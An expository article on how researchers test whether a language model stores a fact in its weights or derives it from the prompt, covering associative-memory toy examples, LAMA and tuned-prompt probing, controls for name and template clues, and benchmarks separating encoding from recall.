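# Testing whether a language model stores a fact in its weights or works it out from the prompt

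## What it means for a fact to be stored in weights

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it calculates a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next, and most current models give "Paris" by far the highest probability. Those five words don't contain the answer, so people say that the model knows the fact, or that its weights, the numbers set by training, store it. Someone who wants to remove a fact from a model, or to find out what a round of training has taught it, needs that claim to have a definite meaning. The claim is hard to check because a model gives an answer only when someone runs it on an input, so every answer depends on both the weights and the input.

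The weights (also called parameters) are the same for every prompt. To process a prompt, the model cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) changes each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model compares the last token's hidden state with a vector for every possible next token and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The process from prompt to probabilities is called a forward pass. Different prompts produce different hidden states.

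Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", attention carries "Michael" over to the vector for "Jordan". An MLP combines the two names into a signal for one person. The weights attached to that signal then add "plays basketball" to the vector, and attention moves this to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The prompt contains only the name and the verb, so "basketball" comes from the weights.

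Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Different wordings can express the same triple, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "What is the capital of France? Paris" do. A triple doesn't have to be true, and a model's weights can also store (France, capital, Rome).

A language model's output depends on both its weights and its prompt, or output = f(weights, prompt). Until someone supplies a prompt, the weights define a function from prompts to outputs but give no answer. The claim that a fact was stored before the prompt arrived is therefore a claim about that function or about the weights themselves.

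### A memory small enough to work by hand

Take (France, capital, Paris) and (Italy, capital, Rome), and give each name a code vector: France = (1,0,0), Italy = (0,1,0), Paris = (1,0), Rome = (0,1). To store a pair, multiply the answer's code by the subject's code turned on its side, which the small ᵀ marks. This gives a grid in which each cell is one number from the answer's code times one number from the subject's. Add the two grids:

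W = Paris·Franceᵀ + Rome·Italyᵀ

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We run a cue by multiplying each row of W by it, position by position, and adding up the products in each row. The cue for France gives 1 from the first row and 0 from the second, and the output (1,0) means Paris. A blurred cue, (0.8,0.6,0), gives (0.8,0.6), so Paris still scores higher than Rome, but its lead shrinks from 1 to 0.2. The zero cue, (0,0,0), gives (0,0), so neither city is ahead, even though W still stores both facts. A third country with the code (0,0,1), about which W stores nothing, also gives (0,0), so we can't tell from the output alone whether the cue or the fact is missing.

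*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this construction to the "correlation matrix memory" that Kohonen defined in 1972. Theorists still use it because, according to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), it isolates storage and retrieval from the surrounding machinery.

The toy example is misleading in one respect, because it gives each fact its own cell. This requires codes that do not overlap, and there are only d such codes of length d. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that with random, slightly overlapping codes, the same kind of matrix can store close to d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if each subject has a different answer. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) sharpens the limit to p log p = d²/2, where p is the number of associations. For d = 1,000, that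 is roughly 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for non-overlapping codes.

Facts stored this way can interfere with each other. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) splits the retrieved output into a signal term, which is the right answer, and a noise term, which is the sum of the other answers, each weighted by how much its cue overlaps with the one in use. If Italy's code were (0.6,0.8,0), the France cue would return (1,0.6), which is Paris at full strength plus Rome at 0.6. Picking the highest score leaves only Paris. Every cell in such a matrix holds a little of many facts, so none belongs to France alone.

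Someone who has W and the list of codes can compute the score aᵀWs for any subject s and answer a without running a cue. The score is 1 for Paris and France, and 0 for Rome and France. Computing it for all four pairs of city and country recovers both facts. The arithmetic is the same as running the cue and checking one score, but the investigator does it on paper.

The grid's six numbers represent a fact only in combination with the list of codes, though. If Paris were (0,1) and Rome (1,0), the same grid would hold (France, capital, Rome). In a real model the codes also come from the weights, through the initial lookup and the earlier layers, so the weights as a whole do determine the fact, but an investigator has to work out the codes.

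Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, call this score "fact salience". They define it for a single-layer transformer as φ(a)ᵀW_Vφ(s), where φ gives a token's code and W_V is the matrix that attention applies to the tokens it draws on. The formula does not include the relation, so a high score shows that the weights link France to Paris, but not whether they link Paris as its capital or as its largest city.

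They also proved that a model can answer wrongly even when the fact is stored in W_V. The toy can reproduce this if its free third position becomes the code for the word "capital" and the third column is set to (0.5,0.7), say because Rome followed that word more often in training. If attention is split equally between "France" and "capital", the output is (0.75,0.35) and the model answers "Paris". If "France" gets a tenth of the attention and "capital" gets the rest, the output is (0.55,0.63) and the model answers "Rome". The France–Paris score is 1 in both cases.

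Something like this happens in full-sized models. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on questions about countries, sports and occupations, using either well-known or obscure subjects, with the same three answers in both sets. On new questions with different answers, training on well-known subjects led to 44.5% accuracy and training on obscure subjects to 37.4%. The Llama-7B model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject's name. Ghosal and colleagues could not compute salience in these models because its definition applies only to a single layer, so they used how often a fact's subject occurs in text instead.

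### Three senses of "without a prompt"

The claim that a fact was stored "before anyone asked" suggests a test without a prompt, and that phrase is ambiguous.

It can mean *input-free*, which requires finding the fact without running the model. Only a direct reading of the weights, such as the score aᵀWs in the toy model, meets this standard. Behavioural tests can't, because even an "empty" prompt usually contains a start-of-text marker, and the model continues it with a likely opening, which need not be about France. An input-free reading still depends on what the investigator looks for. They must either choose a pair to score, such as France and Paris, or score every pair, which for a million subjects and a million answers means a trillion scores.

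A fact can be stored in a *topic-free* sense, meaning that it can be recovered by running the model on an input that doesn't name the subject, the question or the answer, such as a request to say what it learned in its latest round of training. Tests can meet this standard, and researchers have also trained separate systems to describe a weight update, the difference between a model's weights before and after further training. The toy example shows a limit of this approach, because a cue that favours neither country, (1,1,0), returns (1,1), which gives both capitals at equal strength but doesn't show which country each belongs to.

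A prompt can also be *answer-free*, meaning that it names the topic but neither contains the answer nor implies it. This is the ordinary closed-book question, asked without documents or search tools, and a careful test author can meet the standard. "What is the capital of France?" meets it, but "In which city is the Berlin Philharmonic based?" does not, because the orchestra's name contains the answer.

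A fact is stored in a model's weights if they enable the model to give the answer when the prompt contains neither the answer nor enough information to infer it. The prompt may still contain a cue, the part of the input that determines which fact the model recalls. People also often need a question to recall an answer they already know.

### Recall, copying, derivation and guessing

A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact, most simply by copying it from the prompt. If you tell a model that the capital of Qatlan is Ombry, two invented names, it will correctly complete "The capital of Qatlan is" a few lines later. It uses its weights to copy the fact from the prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "parametric" memory, which is in the weights, from "contextual" memory, which a model forms from its input during a run, and "external"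 memory, such as retrieved documents. The paper also describes attention components called induction heads, which copy by matching a pattern earlier in the text and repeating what came after it.

Derived facts are harder to classify. If the prompt gives the premises, the model is doing in-context inference, which belongs with copying. But the premises may also be in the weights. A model whose weights hold (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) and (Paris, country, France) may name the tower's country even if no training text stated it. Philosophers face the same problem with human beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that there are eight planets, and so also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. It is implausible that each of these beliefs has its own entry in the mind. A common reply is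 that the person believes the first explicitly and the rest implicitly, because they follow quickly from it. But how quickly a belief follows is a matter of degree, so the boundary of implicit belief is blurred.

The definition above counts the Eiffel Tower case as stored because the prompt supplied only the cue. The definition is naturally limited to a single forward pass, because once a model writes out intermediate steps, they become part of its input, and later tokens depend on them as they would on any other text.

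A model that guesses also draws on its weights, but it uses what they store about typical answers rather than a fact about the subject. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer, while learning facts, goes through a "hallucination" stage in which it gives the typical distribution of answers for the relation and ignores the subject. Such a model might answer "actor" when asked for anyone's occupation, and it would be right whenever the person was an actor. Changing the subject exposes the guess because the answer stays the same. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) uses similar distinctions to build its test sets. It counts a prediction as exact recall only if the prompt calls for a fact, the model is confident, and the prediction doesn't rely on a heuristic. Predictions made without confidence count as random guesswork, and those that rely on a heuristic count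 as "heuristics recall".

Beckmann shows that the arithmetic alone cannot settle whether a network recalls a fact or works it out. One can describe the output for the blurred cue as retrieval, 0.8 of what W holds for France plus 0.6 of what it holds for Italy. The same output also fits a description as detection, where each row of W is a pattern and each output number measures how well the cue matches it. Both descriptions give the same numbers, and this is true of every matrix product in every network. Beckmann suggests that retrieval and detection might still differ in trained models, depending on whether one input feature dominates an output or many contribute, and proposes a ratio to measure this. Nobody has yet shown that the ratio divides real models into two groups. For now, telling recall from working out depends on changing something and observing the result.

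### Three accounts of knowing

Whether a model that recalls a fact also *knows* it depends on how we define knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two professions prefer different definitions. Three definitions are relevant to testing whether a fact is stored in weights.

On one account, to know a fact is to have an entry for it. This is close to representationalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the majority view of belief among philosophers of mind. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then tells his daughter when a video reminds him. On this account, something in his memory represented the fact in the meantime. Fierro and colleagues give a version for language models, in which a model knows a proposition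 if its "knowledge bank" includes it, but they add that, to their knowledge, nobody had identified such a component. Overlapping codes help to explain why, since a matrix can yield 46,000 facts without storing each one in a separate place. The account also requires that an entry be available for use in reasoning and action. The toy model with its attention on the wrong word has the entry but fails to use it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the same doubt about whole models. It grants that they may have rich internal representations but questions whether these play the role in behaviour that belief requires.

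A second account requires only the behaviour, not a stored entry. In an example from *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, believing that there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to say so when it is relevant, to look there when one wants a beer, and to offer some to a thirsty guest. Much machine-learning practice uses a weaker version of this account. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) credits a model with a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. However, one answer is weak evidence of a disposition. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a rewording of the same sentence with Hamburg. The strictest definition they consider, which few people would meet, also requires the model to believe whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it.

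Dispositions can also stay hidden, as in the encyclopedia's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but says nothing. A model trained to decline certain questions poses a similar problem for the tester. Even reliable answers may not amount to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it is too simple to infer that a model knows the capital of France because it can name it, and then that it believes what it knows, because truth is the standard of correctness for a belief but not for every internal representation.

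This account is often confused with the distinction between "dispositional" beliefs and "occurrent" judgments. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. That belief is dispositional, while an occurrent judgment is one that is active now. Chalmers places dispositional beliefs in a network's weights and occurrent judgments in its activations, the values it computes during a run. Beckmann proposes the same mapping. The mapping concerns only where a standing belief would be, so it is compatible with thinking of beliefs either as entries or as dispositions. Chalmers also suggests that one can ask what model of the world a system has without assuming that it has a mind, and a test of stored facts requires no more than that.

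The remaining account makes knowledge relative to a reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in cipher. In classical information theory it carries full information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could break the cipher. To an officer with a pencil it carries none. They therefore fix a family V of prediction methods that the observer can carry out, and define the usable information in X about Y as

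I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where each H_V is the lowest average error, measured in negative log-probability, that a method in V can reach, first without X and then with it.

To apply this to weights, suppose a coin flip chooses between W and a swapped matrix W′ = Rome·Franceᵀ + Paris·Italyᵀ, and a reader must say which city the chosen matrix assigns to France. Without seeing the matrix, the reader has one bit of uncertainty. A reader who can look at the top left cell removes that uncertainty, so the usable information is one bit. A reader who can only add up the cells gets 2 for either matrix and learns nothing. Usable information therefore depends on the reader, and it also depends on how the matrices vary. If every matrix in the test stored France–Paris, a reader could answer "Paris" without looking, and the usable information would be zero. A reader that has learned geography can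 do the same when the facts are real, so such tests need facts that differ from one model to the next.

Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create usable information, as when someone deciphers a coded message. A stronger reader will therefore find more in the same weights, and its success depends on both the weights and the reader. The model may never use what the reader finds. An investigator auditing a model for private data may not mind that, since the data are a risk if anyone can extract them. The dispositional account is the relevant one for predicting what the model will say. Evidence that a fact is stored according to one account is not automatically evidence that it is stored according to another.

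### Two basic experiments

The output depends on both the weights and the prompt, so an experiment can vary either one. The first kind of experiment keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompt. With the weights set to W, the France cue gives Paris, the Italy cue gives Rome, and the zero cue gives nothing. This shows which inputs produce an answer, and it can reveal that a prompt gives the answer away or that the model ignores the subject. It cannot show how a model that never learned the fact would respond to the same prompts.

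The other comparison holds the prompt fixed and varies the weights. If weights W give Paris and weights W′ give Rome for the same prompt about France, the prompt cannot explain the difference. This is more direct evidence of storage, provided the two sets of weights differ in little besides the fact. Two real models may also differ in how well they interpret questions or how readily they answer, and either difference could change the score even if the stored fact is the same in both.

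Neither experiment shows how much of a single answer came from the weights and how much came from the cue. The score aᵀWs is a product, which is zero if either the cue or the matrix is zero, so we can't say that 70 per cent of "Paris" came from the weights. An experimenter can instead measure how the answer changes when either the cue or the matrix is changed and the other is held fixed.

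## How much of the answer the prompt supplies

The easiest way to test for stored facts is to keep the weights fixed and change the prompt, which anyone who can run the model can do. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, did this on a large scale with LAMA, a benchmark that turns fact triples into sentences with a missing word. The triple (Dante, born in, Florence) becomes "Dante was born in ___". They count a fact as known if the model ranks the right word above every other word in a list of about 21,000. Most of the facts, 34,039 of them, come from Wikidata, a public database. These cover 41 relations, each with one hand-written template that works for any subject.

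The best model tested was BERT-large, which Google researchers released in 2018 and had trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. It got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation would have got 22.0%. The gap depended on the relation. For capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the most common answer scored 1.8%. Where many subjects share an answer, as with birthplaces, the scores were 34.2% and 23.9%. Where a subject can have several answers, as with bordering countries, they were 24.3% and 22.0%. BERT-large clearly used the subject's name when it answered questions about capitals, but the overall score is much weaker evidence that it did so for the other relations.

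### Other wordings of the same question

Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a model that fails with one template might succeed with another. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise this bound in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* by adding templates. They took some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both a subject and its answer, and made others by translating existing templates into German and back.

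One failed prompt is weak evidence that a model doesn't store a fact, because small changes in wording can change the answer. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, which is correct. For the relation between athletes and their positions, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. Using the best single template for each relation raised the accuracy of BERT-base, a smaller version of the model, from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6%.

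If a fact counted as known whenever any of the templates produced the right answer, BERT-base would have scored 52.6%. That figure is harder to interpret, because every extra template gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A score is a lower bound on stored facts only if every right answer comes from a stored fact, and many right answers on LAMA have other explanations.

### Clues in the name and in the template

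Some prompts contain the answer, such as LAMA's questions about who produces the Porsche Cayenne and what the capital of Sarajevo Canton is. In other cases the name only narrows the choice. When Petroni and colleagues tested BERT-large on where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, Rome and Florence tied for first, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. The right answer is Florence, but a reader who had never heard of Conti could have produced the same list from his name.

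Poerner and colleagues made a harder version of LAMA by removing facts with such helpful names. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reports that BERT-base with the hand-written templates scores 21.8% on this version and 31.1% on the full set. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.8%. The 9.3-point drop does not measure how often BERT-base relied on names, because a model can store a fact that it could also have guessed from a name.

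The template can also favour an answer. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with London, regardless of who Adam Doe is, because London often follows "was born in". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied this bias by hiding the subject and recording which answers the template alone produced. It also introduced a test set in which the possible answers occur equally often, so that favouring one brings no advantage. Accuracy was much lower on this set than on LAMA.

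Adding one word to a template can create such a bias. For the relation between people and the offices they hold, Zhong and colleagues compared "has the position of" with "has the position of a". The extra "a" raised the share of subjects that BERT-base called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%, when 27.3% of them were bishops. A template can also rule answers out. Jiang and colleagues found a template for the same relation, "x is elected y", that raised accuracy by 7.9 points. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that "elected" excludes posts such as professor, and so gives the model information that the original question did not.

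Correcting for a model's bias towards common answers doesn't require a new test set. Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaged the results, so that a common answer such as "French" counts no more than a rare one such as "Malayalam". This cuts the score for always giving the most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-base with the hand-written templates falls only from 31.1% to 22.8%, so it was evidently choosing different answers for different subjects. The correction doesn't account for clues in names, because a model that matches Italian names with Italian cities also varies its answers.

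### Prompts that learn the answers

Zhong and colleagues tuned the prompt itself instead of searching for better sentences. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of a template with vectors that need not correspond to any word. It adjusts these vectors in small steps to make the right answers to a set of training facts more probable, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They used 800 training facts for each relation, none of which appeared in LAMA. BERT-base then scored 48.6%.

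Some of this improvement could come from the training facts themselves, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone say where John Donne was born. The training facts show which answers are common. In the data, 60% of the native languages were French and 72% of the continents were Antarctica. They also show which words in a name go with which answers. A simple classifier with no language model, trained on these facts to count such words, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It reached 62.0% on manufacturers, where it learned that products with "BMW" in their names are made by BMW.

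To find out whether tuned prompts exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran OptiPrompt on a version of BERT-base with random weights. This network has never been trained on text, so it stores no facts about the world and any success must come from tuning the prompt. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained weights and 19.9% with the random ones. The results for BERT-large were similar, at 52.7% and 19.3%. Tuning the prompt could thus produce about two-fifths of the trained model's score without any stored facts.

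The 30.9-point difference between 50.8% and 19.9% doesn't measure how much the trained model has stored. It could be too low, because the trained model may also store facts that the random one guessed. It could also be too high, because a prompt may exploit the training facts more effectively when the model has already learned how words relate. AutoPrompt, an earlier method by Shin and colleagues that searches for ordinary words rather than vectors, shows that this happens. It scored 44.6% with trained weights and 0.0% with random ones, but for six relations its prompts made the trained model give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One prompt, a string of words that included "explorers", "municipal" and "consecrated", produced "bishop" for every subject. The control missed this guessing because random weights contain no word associations for AutoPrompt to use.

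Zhong and colleagues therefore also divided LAMA by whether they could predict each fact from the training facts. They counted a fact as predictable if the word-counting classifier got it right, or if BERT did after they discarded all its original weights, or only its word vectors, and trained it on the same facts. There were 10,546 predictable facts and 23,493 others.

| BERT-base's accuracy on | Hand-written prompts | Best mined or paraphrased prompts | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
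|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable facts | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Other facts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

Compared with the hand-written prompts, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on the predictable facts and only 2.4 on the others. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 and 8.7. Most of the improvement from tuning therefore came on facts that could be guessed, but OptiPrompt also seems to have retrieved some facts that the other prompts missed. Some of the facts not classed as predictable may still be predictable by an untested method.

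Kalo and Fichtel, reviewing this work in 2022, concluded that performance on LAMA is mostly due to educated guessing and to recalling the training facts. This fairly describes the gains from tuning but is too strong for the hand-written prompts, which nobody had fitted to training facts and which still scored 24.3% on the facts that were hardest to guess.

### Dividing out the prompt's share

The controls so far correct the score for a whole benchmark. To do the same for a single fact, one can run the template with the subject and again without it, and compare the probabilities of the right answer:

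score = p(object | subject, relation) / p(object | relation)

The denominator is the quantity Cao and colleagues studied by hiding the subject. A score of 1 means naming the subject made no difference.

In one invented case, a model gives French a probability of 0.30 as a singer's native language, and 0.25 when the prompt leaves out the singer's name, so the score is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. In another, it gives Ghent a probability of 0.10 as a chemist's birthplace, and 0.001 when the prompt leaves out the chemist's name, so the score is 0.10/0.001 = 100. The second case is much better evidence that the fact is stored, because the model would almost never have answered Ghent without the chemist's name. A test that looks only at the top answer could give the opposite result. It would mark French correct if no other language had a probability above 0.30, and Ghent wrong if Brussels had a probability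 of 0.15.

The logarithm of the ratio is an amount of information, about 0.26 bits for the singer and 6.6 bits for the chemist. Its average over many facts has the same form as the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined, with the subject's name as X and the answer as Y.

A model can store a fact and still have a low ratio. If it gives French a probability of 0.60 without any subject, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.60, or about 1.7, even if adding the subject raises the probability to 1. A high ratio can also come from an answer that remains very unlikely. Raising a probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 gives a ratio of 100, but the model would produce that answer only once in ten thousand tries. It helps to report the probability alongside the ratio.

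The more serious problem is that the ratio counts everything the name contributes as evidence of storage, including clues in the name itself. Suppose the chemist has a typically Flemish name, and the model gives Ghent a probability of 0.08 for an invented person with a similar name. With that probability as the denominator, the chemist's score falls from 100 to 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, and nearly all the evidence of storage disappears. The prompt used for the denominator has to contain every clue that the tester wants to exclude, and replacing the subject with a blank excludes only the template's bias.

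A model might also give Paris a high probability after any question about France, just because the two words often occur together. Dividing the probability of Paris as France's capital by its probability under unrelated questions about France would reveal this. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023), KaRR, a score that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses such a ratio to compare the specified relation with irrelevant ones. It also reduces the effect of using one name rather than another for the same person, place or relation.

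### Consistent answers about invented people

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* sorts a model's predictions by how the model probably arrived at them. It counts a prediction as confident if it is among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings of the question. It then checks for words shared between subject and answer, for personal names that hint at the answer, and for answers that the template favours regardless of the subject. It also uses the number of times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 to estimate whether the model is likely to have memorised the fact, because models more often recall facts about popular subjects. A prediction counts as exact recall only if it is correct and passes all of these checks.

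For their examples of heuristics, the researchers invented people. No model can have stored where an invented person was born, so any confident answer must come from something else. GPT-2 XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave confident answers that fitted one of the known biases, and the researchers collected 1,868 such pairs of invented person and answer. They collected 2,062 from the larger Llama 2 13B. A name that suggests Korea does so however the question is worded, so a model can give the same answer to several wordings, which is often treated as a sign of knowledge, without having stored the fact.

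The checks also cast doubt on an influential set of test facts. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, researchers had used 1,209 items from the CounterFact dataset that the model completes correctly. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* classes 510 of them (42%) as likely to rest on heuristics. It also finds that 365 (30%) are about subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. An item can belong to both groups.

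These are estimates of what the model probably did. Finding "Porsche" in a question about a Porsche shows that a clue was available, but the model may also have stored the fact. The filters also miss some clues, particularly in the names of things other than people. They work better for assembling a clean set of recalled facts, as the researchers do, than for counting how many facts a model has stored. The researchers' set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 facts.

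### Fifty examples in place of a question

Because the wording of a prompt can bias the answer, one option is to leave the wording out. Wu and colleagues call their version of this the zero-prompt estimator. To test for Einstein's year of birth, they give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue. The input never mentions birth, so the model has to infer the relation from the examples.

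The name is misleading, because the method uses a long prompt. Wu and colleagues found that models need many examples to identify both the question and the form of the answer, and settled on 50. Across four models and 12 relations, the models produced a 0.61 share of the facts with this method, 0.45 with human-written templates and 0.32 with mined templates. Part of this advantage came from showing the model what an answer looks like. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers, so that the model didn't have to produce the right format, the scores were 0.78, 0.71 and 0.50.

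The examples could help the model to guess, as the training facts did for OptiPrompt. A list of 50 people and their native languages, for instance, shows which languages are common. One experiment partly controls for this. The researchers took a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their years of birth, and replaced 40 entries with invented names and years. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, gave the invented years probabilities close to zero, while its average for the real ones was about 0.85 once it had read enough of the list. This shows that the preceding examples had not enabled it to guess a year of birth, so its success with the laureates is good evidence that it had stored their years of birth. The result may not carry over to relations with few possible answers, such as continents, where guessing is much easier.

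The invented entries made the model's answers about the surrounding laureates only slightly worse. Giving 40 real laureates the wrong years hurt the answers much more. A tester therefore needs to supply correct examples, but the model doesn't have to know them already.

Wu and colleagues also point out that their method tests something slightly different from an ordinary question. A model that continues "France Paris Spain Madrid Germany" with "Berlin" has related Germany to Berlin in the same way as the other pairs, but it may not connect that relation with the word "capital". The prompt "The capital of Germany is" tests that connection rather than the analogy. When they applied the estimator to models before and after training to follow instructions, the trained versions nearly always scored lower. They take this to mean that the extra training reduces how much knowledge can be extracted.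 The facts may still be in the weights, since the same training could have made the models worse at continuing bare lists.

### Verdicts that change with the format

Newer models can answer full questions, but their scores still depend on the question format. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on 931 facts about which country a place is in. Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, got 34.89% right when completing sentences and 73.25% when answering questions. Flan-T5-XXL got 51.47% right when completing sentences but only 31.01% when answering questions, so neither format works best for every model. True-or-false statements can be a worse test than either. The small model BLOOMZ-1b1 correctly rejected 99.89% of the false statements but accepted only 0.11% of the true ones, as would happen if it answered "false" to nearly everything.

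Wang and colleagues propose measuring this instability directly. For each fact, they measure the probability of the right answer when the prompt states the fact, then how much that probability changes under other prompts. A small change is a sign of reliable recall, although for the baseline measurement the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested whether six methods for judging if a model knows something give consistent verdicts. Some methods ask the model how confident it is, while others use the probability of its answer or train a classifier on its hidden states. The researchers applied each method to multiple-choice exam questions, then applied it again after making changes that should not matter, such as adding a space, introducing a typo or shuffling the answer options.

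They report that such changes reduced consistency to as little as about 31%. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of two overlaps, so it is low if either one is low. Of the questions that at least one run classifies as "known", the first overlap is the share that both runs do. The second is the same measure for "unknown" questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.31 when the method was to ask the model for its confidence and the options were swapped. The overlap was 0.72 for known questions and only 0.20 for unknown ones, so the score was low even though 74% of the verdicts stayed the same.

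From those numbers, we can estimate that the two runs agreed that the model knew roughly 675 of the 1,000 answers and did not know roughly 65, and disagreed on the other 260. If the disagreements were evenly split, each run put about 195 questions in the "does not know" group. Two runs that each picked 195 questions at random would agree on 69% of all questions, so with 74% agreement, the method was only slightly better than chance at identifying the same unknown answers twice.

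One reason a verdict could change between runs was that the model gave a different answer. Among the questions counted as known in both runs, the model chose the same answer only 76% of the time. Adding one worked example to the prompt often disrupted the results more than shuffling the options did. With a method that asks the model whether it needs more information, the consistency score fell to 0.04 for Mistral-7B, probably because the model copied the "No" in the example.

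Different methods can also disagree about the same model and prompt. On a test of everyday reasoning, Zhao and colleagues compared a method that asks for the model's confidence with one that checks whether the model chooses an added option, "none of the above". For Mistral-7B, the two methods agreed on only 7% of the questions. They can disagree on the other 93% only if one accepts nearly everything that the other rejects, which suggests that they use very different thresholds for knowing rather than finding different facts.

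## Separating a missing fact from a failure to recall it

A model that answers a question wrongly may not have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to recall it. More training data or a larger model could fix the first problem, while the second may need only a better cue. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by asking about each fact in ten ways, some with much stronger cues than others. They use *encoding* to mean that a fact is present in the weights, and *recall* to mean that the model succeeds in producing an encoded fact.

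### Ten questions about each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and used web search to reject those with more than one right answer. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

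Two of the ten questions test encoding. Both give the model the page's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text, which in this case breaks off after "along with bassist". In the other, a question about the bassist's name follows the passage. If the model learned the fact from this page, it did so under conditions close to these.

Four questions test what the model knows without seeing the passage. Two *direct* questions, worded differently, ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians. Two *reverse* questions ask which band Paterson formed with them. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

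The researchers tested 13 models with and without "thinking", which means writing intermediate text before answering. They collected eight responses to each question in each mode, or about 4.5 million in total, and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade them. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct and unusable responses don't count, so three correct responses, one incorrect response and four of these others give 3/4 = 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Together, these results place each fact in one of five profiles:

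| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
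| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

The strongest models tested, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. They encoded but failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11% and 12% with thinking. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model had far fewer encoding failures than the 1-billion-parameter model but more recall failures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in the strongest models.

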